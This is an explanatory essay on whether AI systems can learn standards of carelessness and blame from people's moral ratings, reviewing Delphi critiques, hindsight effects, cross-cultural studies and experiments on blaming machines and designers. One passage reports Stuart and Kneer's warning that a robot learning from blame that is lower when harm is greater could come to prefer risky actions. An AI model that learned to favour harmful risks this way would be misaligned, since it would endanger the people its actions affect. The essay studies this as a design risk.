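An AI system could use a model of lay judgment to predict complaints, to explain an accident or to decide how careful to be. The last use needs the most justification, because it makes people's ratings the system's own standard. Critics can object that popular opinion does not show what is right, that some of it looks mistaken, that societies disagree, and that people judge machines differently from how they judge each other.

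### From what people judge to what is right

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that any program that produces moral judgments is prescribing, whatever its developers intended. They were criticizing Delphi, the Allen Institute's program for labelling conduct as moral or immoral. Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it captures what people think. But when someone describes a new situation and the program answers "it's wrong", that answer is a recommendation.

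Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's moral judgments. The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate, because the ox has a true weight and the errors fall on both sides of it. They deny that moral questions have answers of this kind. They point out that hostility to Roma people is a majority view in some parts of Europe, and that people once widely accepted slavery. Societies revise such views through argument, which isn't possible with an average. No one is clearly accountable for the average either, because the crowd workers who supplied the judgments have no control over the verdicts a program later derives from them.

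Whether Cynthia was careless depends partly on how often children hide in roadside leaves. That is a matter of fact, and a crowd might estimate it well if people guessed before they knew what happened. It also depends on how much trouble she should take to avoid a given risk, which is not a fact of that kind. Public opinion still has some authority here that it lacks in the case of prejudice. People who share a road rely on each other to take the usual precautions, so what they expect of each other is evidence of what they owe each other, though not conclusive evidence, because the usual precautions may be too lax.

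The best reply to Talat and colleagues is that a system can predict lay judgments without acting on them. They accept that such data might help to describe a population's moral views, if researchers justify the method against surveys and other established tools. A system used this way would give a description, such as "most people surveyed would call this careless", rather than the verdict "this is careless". A hospital program could choose a dose by expected harm and use predicted blame only to warn staff that a family may find the decision hard to accept. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, add that designers need to know how people will react to artificial agents even if those reactions are philosophically mistaken.

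This reply works only if the program's predictions of blame don't affect its decisions. If the program avoids actions because people would blame it for them, average opinion is influencing what it does, and the objection applies again. The designers then at least have a specific choice to defend, which is how much weight they gave to predicted blame.

Developers also need to check that the labels express moral judgments. Delphi's output was "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral. A data set of careless behavior could easily mix acts that endanger only the actor with acts that endanger others.

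### Which version of people's judgments?

A developer who relies on lay judgment still has to choose which judgments to use. The table compares three options for the case where Cynthia is careless.

| Source of the standard | What a system would learn | What this presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings as people first give them | Slightly more blame and much more punishment if the children die | Outcomes properly affect what she deserves, or the influence of luck averages out |
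| Ratings with the effect of hindsight removed | The same blame for the same foreseeable risk, but perhaps more punishment if the children die | A worse outcome misleads people about the risk, and someone can say how large the risk looked beforehand |
| Judgments people endorse after comparing both endings | Equal blame according to most people, but no agreement about punishment | Considered judgments have more authority than first reactions |

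#### Raw ratings

First reactions to an accident depend partly on who caused it and whether the person judging is distracted. Kupfer and colleagues describe an American experiment in which strong political partisans judged wrongdoers from their own side or the other. Learning that a violation was accidental, or that the person had a good reason for it, reduced blame less when the wrongdoer was from the other side. A politically balanced sample of raters might cancel out this bias, but it would not cancel out the effect of distraction, because distraction consistently makes people rely more on the outcome.

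There is still a case for using raw punishment ratings. Suppose one pile of sticks in 1,000 hides children, and people would give a driver who carelessly drives into a pile ten years in jail for killing children but nothing for hitting only sticks. The expected penalty for driving in without looking is 10 years ÷ 1,000, or just under four days in jail, which is a good reason to stop and look. A system that weighted penalties by their probability could therefore learn to be careful from judgments that depend heavily on luck.

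Strict liability, which makes people legally responsible for harm even if they were not at fault, works in a similar way. According to Kupfer and colleagues, a common justification is that it places the burden of care on whoever can best avoid the risk. But this approach requires the system to already have information about the risk, and the penalty must be proportional to the harm.

#### Removing hindsight

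Developers who collect ratings before raters know the outcome, or subtract the outcome's effect afterwards, treat that effect as an error. Nobes and colleagues argue that it partly reflects information about which precautions were needed. If so, removing the whole effect would discard that information along with the bias. Developers could avoid this by giving raters a list of the available precautions without revealing the outcome.

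Correcting the perceived risk would not remove the whole outcome effect either, as the expert testimony in the flood story showed.

#### Comparing cases

People who see both endings mostly agree about blame but are more divided about punishment, as in the bath story. A system that recommends sentences would need a further principle to settle this disagreement.

Participants also compare the two cases in private, without hearing anyone else's objections, so the exercise falls well short of the public debate that Talat and colleagues want. People can also compare cases carefully and still endorse a prejudice.

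A system that only has to decide which precautions to take can avoid much of this difficulty. It needs to judge conduct but not decide punishment, and removing hindsight and comparing cases give roughly the same judgments of conduct. The choice between these methods matters much more for a system that advises courts or insurers.

### Societies that judge accidents differently

Most of the experiments on accidents used participants from Europe and North America. For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. Each participant heard four stories about someone who hit a person, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or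 ate a forbidden food. The researchers varied whether the person acted on purpose or by accident, or had a motive for or against the act. Participants then rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment, and how it would affect the person's reputation.

Overall, acting on purpose or with a motive multiplied the odds of a one-step harsher rating by about five. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of southern Africa or on Yasawa Island in Fiji.

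A second set of stories gave the person an excuse for hitting someone. Virtually every society largely excused people who hit someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket of water and put out a fire. An honest mistake, such as thinking two people were fighting when they were playing, was a strong excuse in Los Angeles but no excuse on Yasawa. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere consider reasons for action in some cases, but societies differ in which reasons count and when.

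#### Accidents and failed attempts

McNamara, Willard and colleagues studied Yasawa more closely in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*. Indigenous Fijians there have norms that discourage speculating about what others are thinking, which anthropologists call opacity of mind norms. The study compared 151 Yasawans with 219 Fijians of Indian descent, who also value family and community highly but do not have these norms, and with 561 Americans and Canadians. Participants judged harmful accidents, failed attempts to harm and successful attempts on five-point scales. The table shows the differences in average ratings.

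| Comparison | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or failed attempt: which is worse? | Accident, by 0.20 | Failed attempt, by 0.85 | Failed attempt, by 0.50 |
| Accident or failed attempt: which deserves more punishment? | Accident, by 0.15 (borderline) | Failed attempt, by 0.55 | Failed attempt, by 0.46 |
| How much worse is intentional harm than an accident? | 0.29 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
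| How much more punishment does intentional harm deserve? | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.40 |

Only the Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts. They still considered intent, however, and the extra punishment they gave for intentional harm was almost the same as in North America.

In a second study, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students first listed either thoughts or actions that God would want or not want from people. Yasawans also answered about ancestor spirits. Yasawans who listed thoughts rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse and 0.97 points more deserving of punishment than those who listed actions. Their ratings of accidents did not differ significantly, and neither did the Canadians' ratings. McNamara and colleagues conclude that Yasawans can readily use information about intentions but do not usually think of it when they judge.

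#### Ignoring intent or expecting more care?

Nobes and colleagues suggest instead that Yasawans are especially sensitive to negligence. In the story about hitting someone, a man at a crowded party trips and strikes a seated guest in the face. People could think he should have looked where he was going, but neither team varied or measured negligence. Barrett mentions in Live Science's *Right or Wrong?* that some participants said things like "you should not be so careless" about accidental harm.

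In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) also suggest that some of the differences come from different standards of reasonable care. For example, people who depend on scarce water may think nobody should put anything in a shared well, whatever they believe about it.

This explanation fits some of the results well. Thinking about thoughts did not make Yasawans more lenient about accidents, which makes sense if they expect great care. But the explanation does not account for why they judged failed attempts 0.3 to 0.4 points less bad than the other two groups did. They also considered the accidents less accidental than the other groups did, by more than a point on the five-point scale, so they may have suspected a hidden purpose. All three explanations could be partly right.

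Comparing ratings between societies is also risky because, as McNamara and colleagues warn, people in different places may use the same scale differently. *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, from Cognition and Culture, argues that richer observation of each society would have cast doubt on the numerical comparisons in the ten-society study. It is safer to compare ratings within a group, such as those for accidents and failed attempts.

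#### When people consider the agent's mind

In their review, Kupfer and colleagues explain such differences by proposing that people consider a wrongdoer's mental states when a more accurate judgment is worth the effort and the social risk. Knowing someone's intentions is most useful to people who can choose whom to deal with in future. It is less useful where kinship fixes most relationships, and arguing about intentions can prolong a feud. People under threat may condemn harm whatever its cause, to deter it.

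These judgments differ by age as well as by country. According to the same review, people aged about 60 to 90 condemn accidental harm more than younger adults do and are more inclined to infer negligence. A developer who recruited mostly young raters would unintentionally get a more lenient standard.

Barrett and Saxe emphasise the purpose of the judgment. In Madagascar, someone who accidentally kills a neighbour's chicken apologises and pays for it, while someone who kills it deliberately faces a village assembly and extra damages. American courts also separate compensation from punitive damages. A society that makes people pay for accidents may not be blaming them, so a data set that mixes compensation with blame could make two societies look more different than they are.

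#### Whose standard should a system learn?

Why societies judge accidents differently affects what a system has to learn. If societies share a way of judging but expect different amounts of care, developers can use one model everywhere and change its inputs, such as how dangerous it is to put something in a well. If some societies give intent little weight, developers need different models for them. Averaging judgments across societies would work in neither case. If half the people affected consider an accidental poisoning as bad as a deliberate one (10 out of 10) and the other half excuse it (2 out of 10), the average of 6 matches nobody's opinion.

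A machine could instead follow local opinion. This makes sense for precautions, because local people bear the risk and often know the dangers best, but it is harder to justify for blame. A person accused of poisoning a well by mistake has an interest in an accurate judgment of what he knew, even if most of his neighbours would ignore that. The raters are also often not local. Talat and colleagues report that where Delphi's source data sets recorded who the raters were, most identified as white and American.

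### Do people hold machines to the same standard?

A system that matched everyone's judgments of human accidents could still surprise people if they expect something different from machines. Three lines of research have examined whether they do, with differing results.

#### Less forgiveness for machines

*Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, César Hidalgo's article in Scientific American, describes dozens of his team's experiments, in which thousands of Americans judged the same event as the action of either a person or a machine. The events included an excavator accidentally digging up a grave and a tsunami warning system failing to alert a town. People forgave machines less than humans for accidents, especially when someone was physically hurt.

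The team then modelled how wrong an action seemed from participants' ratings of harm and of perceived intention. Wrongness depended on harm multiplied by intention for humans, but almost entirely on harm for machines. With invented weights, the two rules might be

human: wrongness = 0.1 × harm × intention

machine: wrongness = 0.5 × harm

On scales from 0 to 10, the model gives an accident with a harm of 8 and a perceived intention of 1 a score of 0.8 for a human and 4 for a machine. If the intention is 9, the human scores 7.2 and the machine still scores 4. Because the machine scores higher in the first case and lower in the second, a general dislike of machines doesn't explain the difference. But the model has no term for carelessness, so it can't rule out that people judged a failed machine partly as badly made or poorly maintained, and not only by the result. Hidalgo's article also gives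 no effect sizes.

#### Less blame when harm occurs

Stuart and Kneer found almost the opposite. Each of their 513 American participants read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or an artificially intelligent robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. Many people become seriously ill if the season is dry, but nobody does if it is rainy.

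Knowledge mattered most, explaining 22% of the variation in blame (partial eta squared). Participants blamed the firm about as much as the employee. But when people became ill, participants blamed the robot less than the firm or the employee. They also blamed the robot less when people became ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the *inverse outcome effect*.

These results come from one story, and the effect is most doubtful for accidents. The robot got significantly less blame than the human for causing illness when it knew about the pollution (p = .047), but not when it did not know (p = .078). There is stronger evidence that outcomes affect blame differently for robots and humans, since that interaction was clearly significant, although small (partial eta squared = .04).

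Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. When nobody gets hurt, people have less need to find one, so they blame the robot freely. Stuart and Kneer warn that, in value learning, a robot that gets less blame when it does more harm could learn to prefer risky actions.

#### Judging the designers

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked people directly about the designers. In their story, a runaway train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Each of 1,002 American adults judged one of four agents.

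| Agent | Permissible to divert the train | Should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot to divert it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the robot and the repairman similarly. Mentioning the engineers reduced approval, whether participants judged the robot or the engineers. Compared with the robot alone, fewer people thought that the programmed robot should divert the train (p = .008) or that the engineers should program it to do so (p = .001). The differences from the repairman were less clear, and on the "should" question they were not significant.

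Chen and Xie suggest two reasons. Programming a sacrifice turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, and some people object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. They conclude that developers could choose among three standards: how a human should act, how an AI system should act, and how a designer should program one.

#### Explaining the conflict

The studies measured different things. Hidalgo's model predicts judgments of wrongness, the inverse outcome effect concerns blame, and Chen and Xie asked what was permissible in a deliberate choice. People could think that a machine's accident was very wrong and still blame someone else for it. The different measures cannot be the whole explanation, because Stuart and Kneer also asked about wrongness and found no overall difference between robots and humans.

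The stories also differ in who else could be responsible. Jarvis the robot works for a named company, which readers can blame for the illness. A story about a failed warning system may leave readers with only the machine to blame. If people shift blame from machines to humans, mentioning engineers should make them blame the machine less. Chen and Xie found that mentioning engineers made people stricter about what the robot may do, but they did not measure blame, so their result does not test this.

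What the machine knew may matter too. Stuart and Kneer told participants whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and participants were as willing to say the robot "knew" as they were to say the employee did. Hidalgo's participants had to infer any intention themselves. People may judge a machine mainly by its results when the story leaves out what it knew or intended.

Hidalgo's finding comes from many more scenarios, so it is the better guide to how people will generally react to a machine's accident. The inverse outcome effect is mainly a warning that blame for a machine may be a poor measure of how badly it behaved.

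### Can a machine be negligent?

Negligently overlooking a risk seems to require a mind that could have noticed it. Ordinary people are nonetheless willing to say that a robot knew something. When Stuart and Kneer offered participants more cautious descriptions, such as that the robot "had information" about the pollution, participants did not prefer these for the robot any more than for the employee. But these responses do not show that the robot knew about the pollution.

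As Kupfer and colleagues explain, civil negligence usually depends on what a reasonable person would have done, not on what the defendant was thinking. For example, an English court judged a learner driver by the standard of a qualified one. By this test, a hospital program is negligent if it relies on a patient's year-old weight when a reasonable system would have requested a new measurement, whether or not the program has beliefs.

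This test would also cover a program that could not have done better, such as one that never receives the date of the record. Under the Path Model's requirement of capacity, a program can fail to take care only if it has the relevant information, can use it and has some way to act on it. Suppose a program correctly answers that a year-old weight is unreliable whenever someone asks, but never raises the problem itself. That is fairly close to what Sarin and Cushman call a failure of thought. If the program cannot recognise the problem even when asked, it lacks an ability and is not negligent.

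The standard for a reasonable system would differ from that for a reasonable person. A program can check the date on every record with almost no effort, so by the Hand formula it should check even when the risk is tiny. A busy nurse might have an excuse for missing the date but, unlike the program, she can see that a patient has lost weight. People's ratings of nurses would therefore be a poor guide to how careful the program should be, even if the same principle applied to both.

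Calling a program negligent can guide its training, but it does not make the program answerable to anyone. Talat and colleagues insist that we hold agents, but not machines, accountable for what they do. If a program harms a patient, the family can demand reasons, an apology or compensation only from people and organisations.

### When the carelessness is the developer's

A developer can be careless in the ordinary sense, because its staff have beliefs and can take precautions. Suppose the hospital program gives an overdose after using a patient's old weight. If the developer's tests had revealed the problem and it released the program anyway without good reason, the developer was reckless. If nobody thought to test the program with old records, the developer was probably negligent. If the program asked for a new weight and the hospital had switched off such requests, the hospital may be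 at fault instead. If everyone took reasonable precautions against a very rare fault, perhaps nobody was careless.

The Hand formula helps explain why a developer might owe more care than a nurse. Suppose a test for old weights costs $50,000 and the program will calculate a million doses. The test costs five cents per dose, far less than having a nurse double-check each one. If the fault causes an overdose once in 10,000 doses, skipping the test leads to about 100 overdoses. Developers also decide in advance, with time to think, while a nurse may have to decide in a hurry. There is therefore a strong case for judging accidents by Chen and Xie's third standard, how a designer should program a system. Their experiment involved a deliberate sacrifice, so it does not show that people would apply this standard to carelessness.

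Liability is again a poor guide to blame. Kupfer and colleagues note that many legal systems hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Many British and American jurisdictions once excused owners for a dog's first bite, assuming they did not yet know the dog was dangerous, but many now hold owners liable from the first bite. Lawmakers could treat an AI system's first accident either way without deciding that its developer was careless.

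Barrett and Saxe report that American college students apply a stricter standard of liability to a truck driver's accident with a cyclist if the trip was for business. Ordinary Americans also accept that a business should pay for injuries that nobody in it intended or could reasonably have foreseen. A model that learned negligence from such judgments would classify almost every company whose product hurt someone as negligent.

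Hindsight also affects judgments of developers. A developer may have had a list of thousands of possible faults and time to test only a few hundred, yet after an overdose it seems obvious that someone should have tested old weights. To judge whether the developer chose well, investigators would need the whole list as it stood before the accident, with the developer's estimates of how likely and how serious each fault was.
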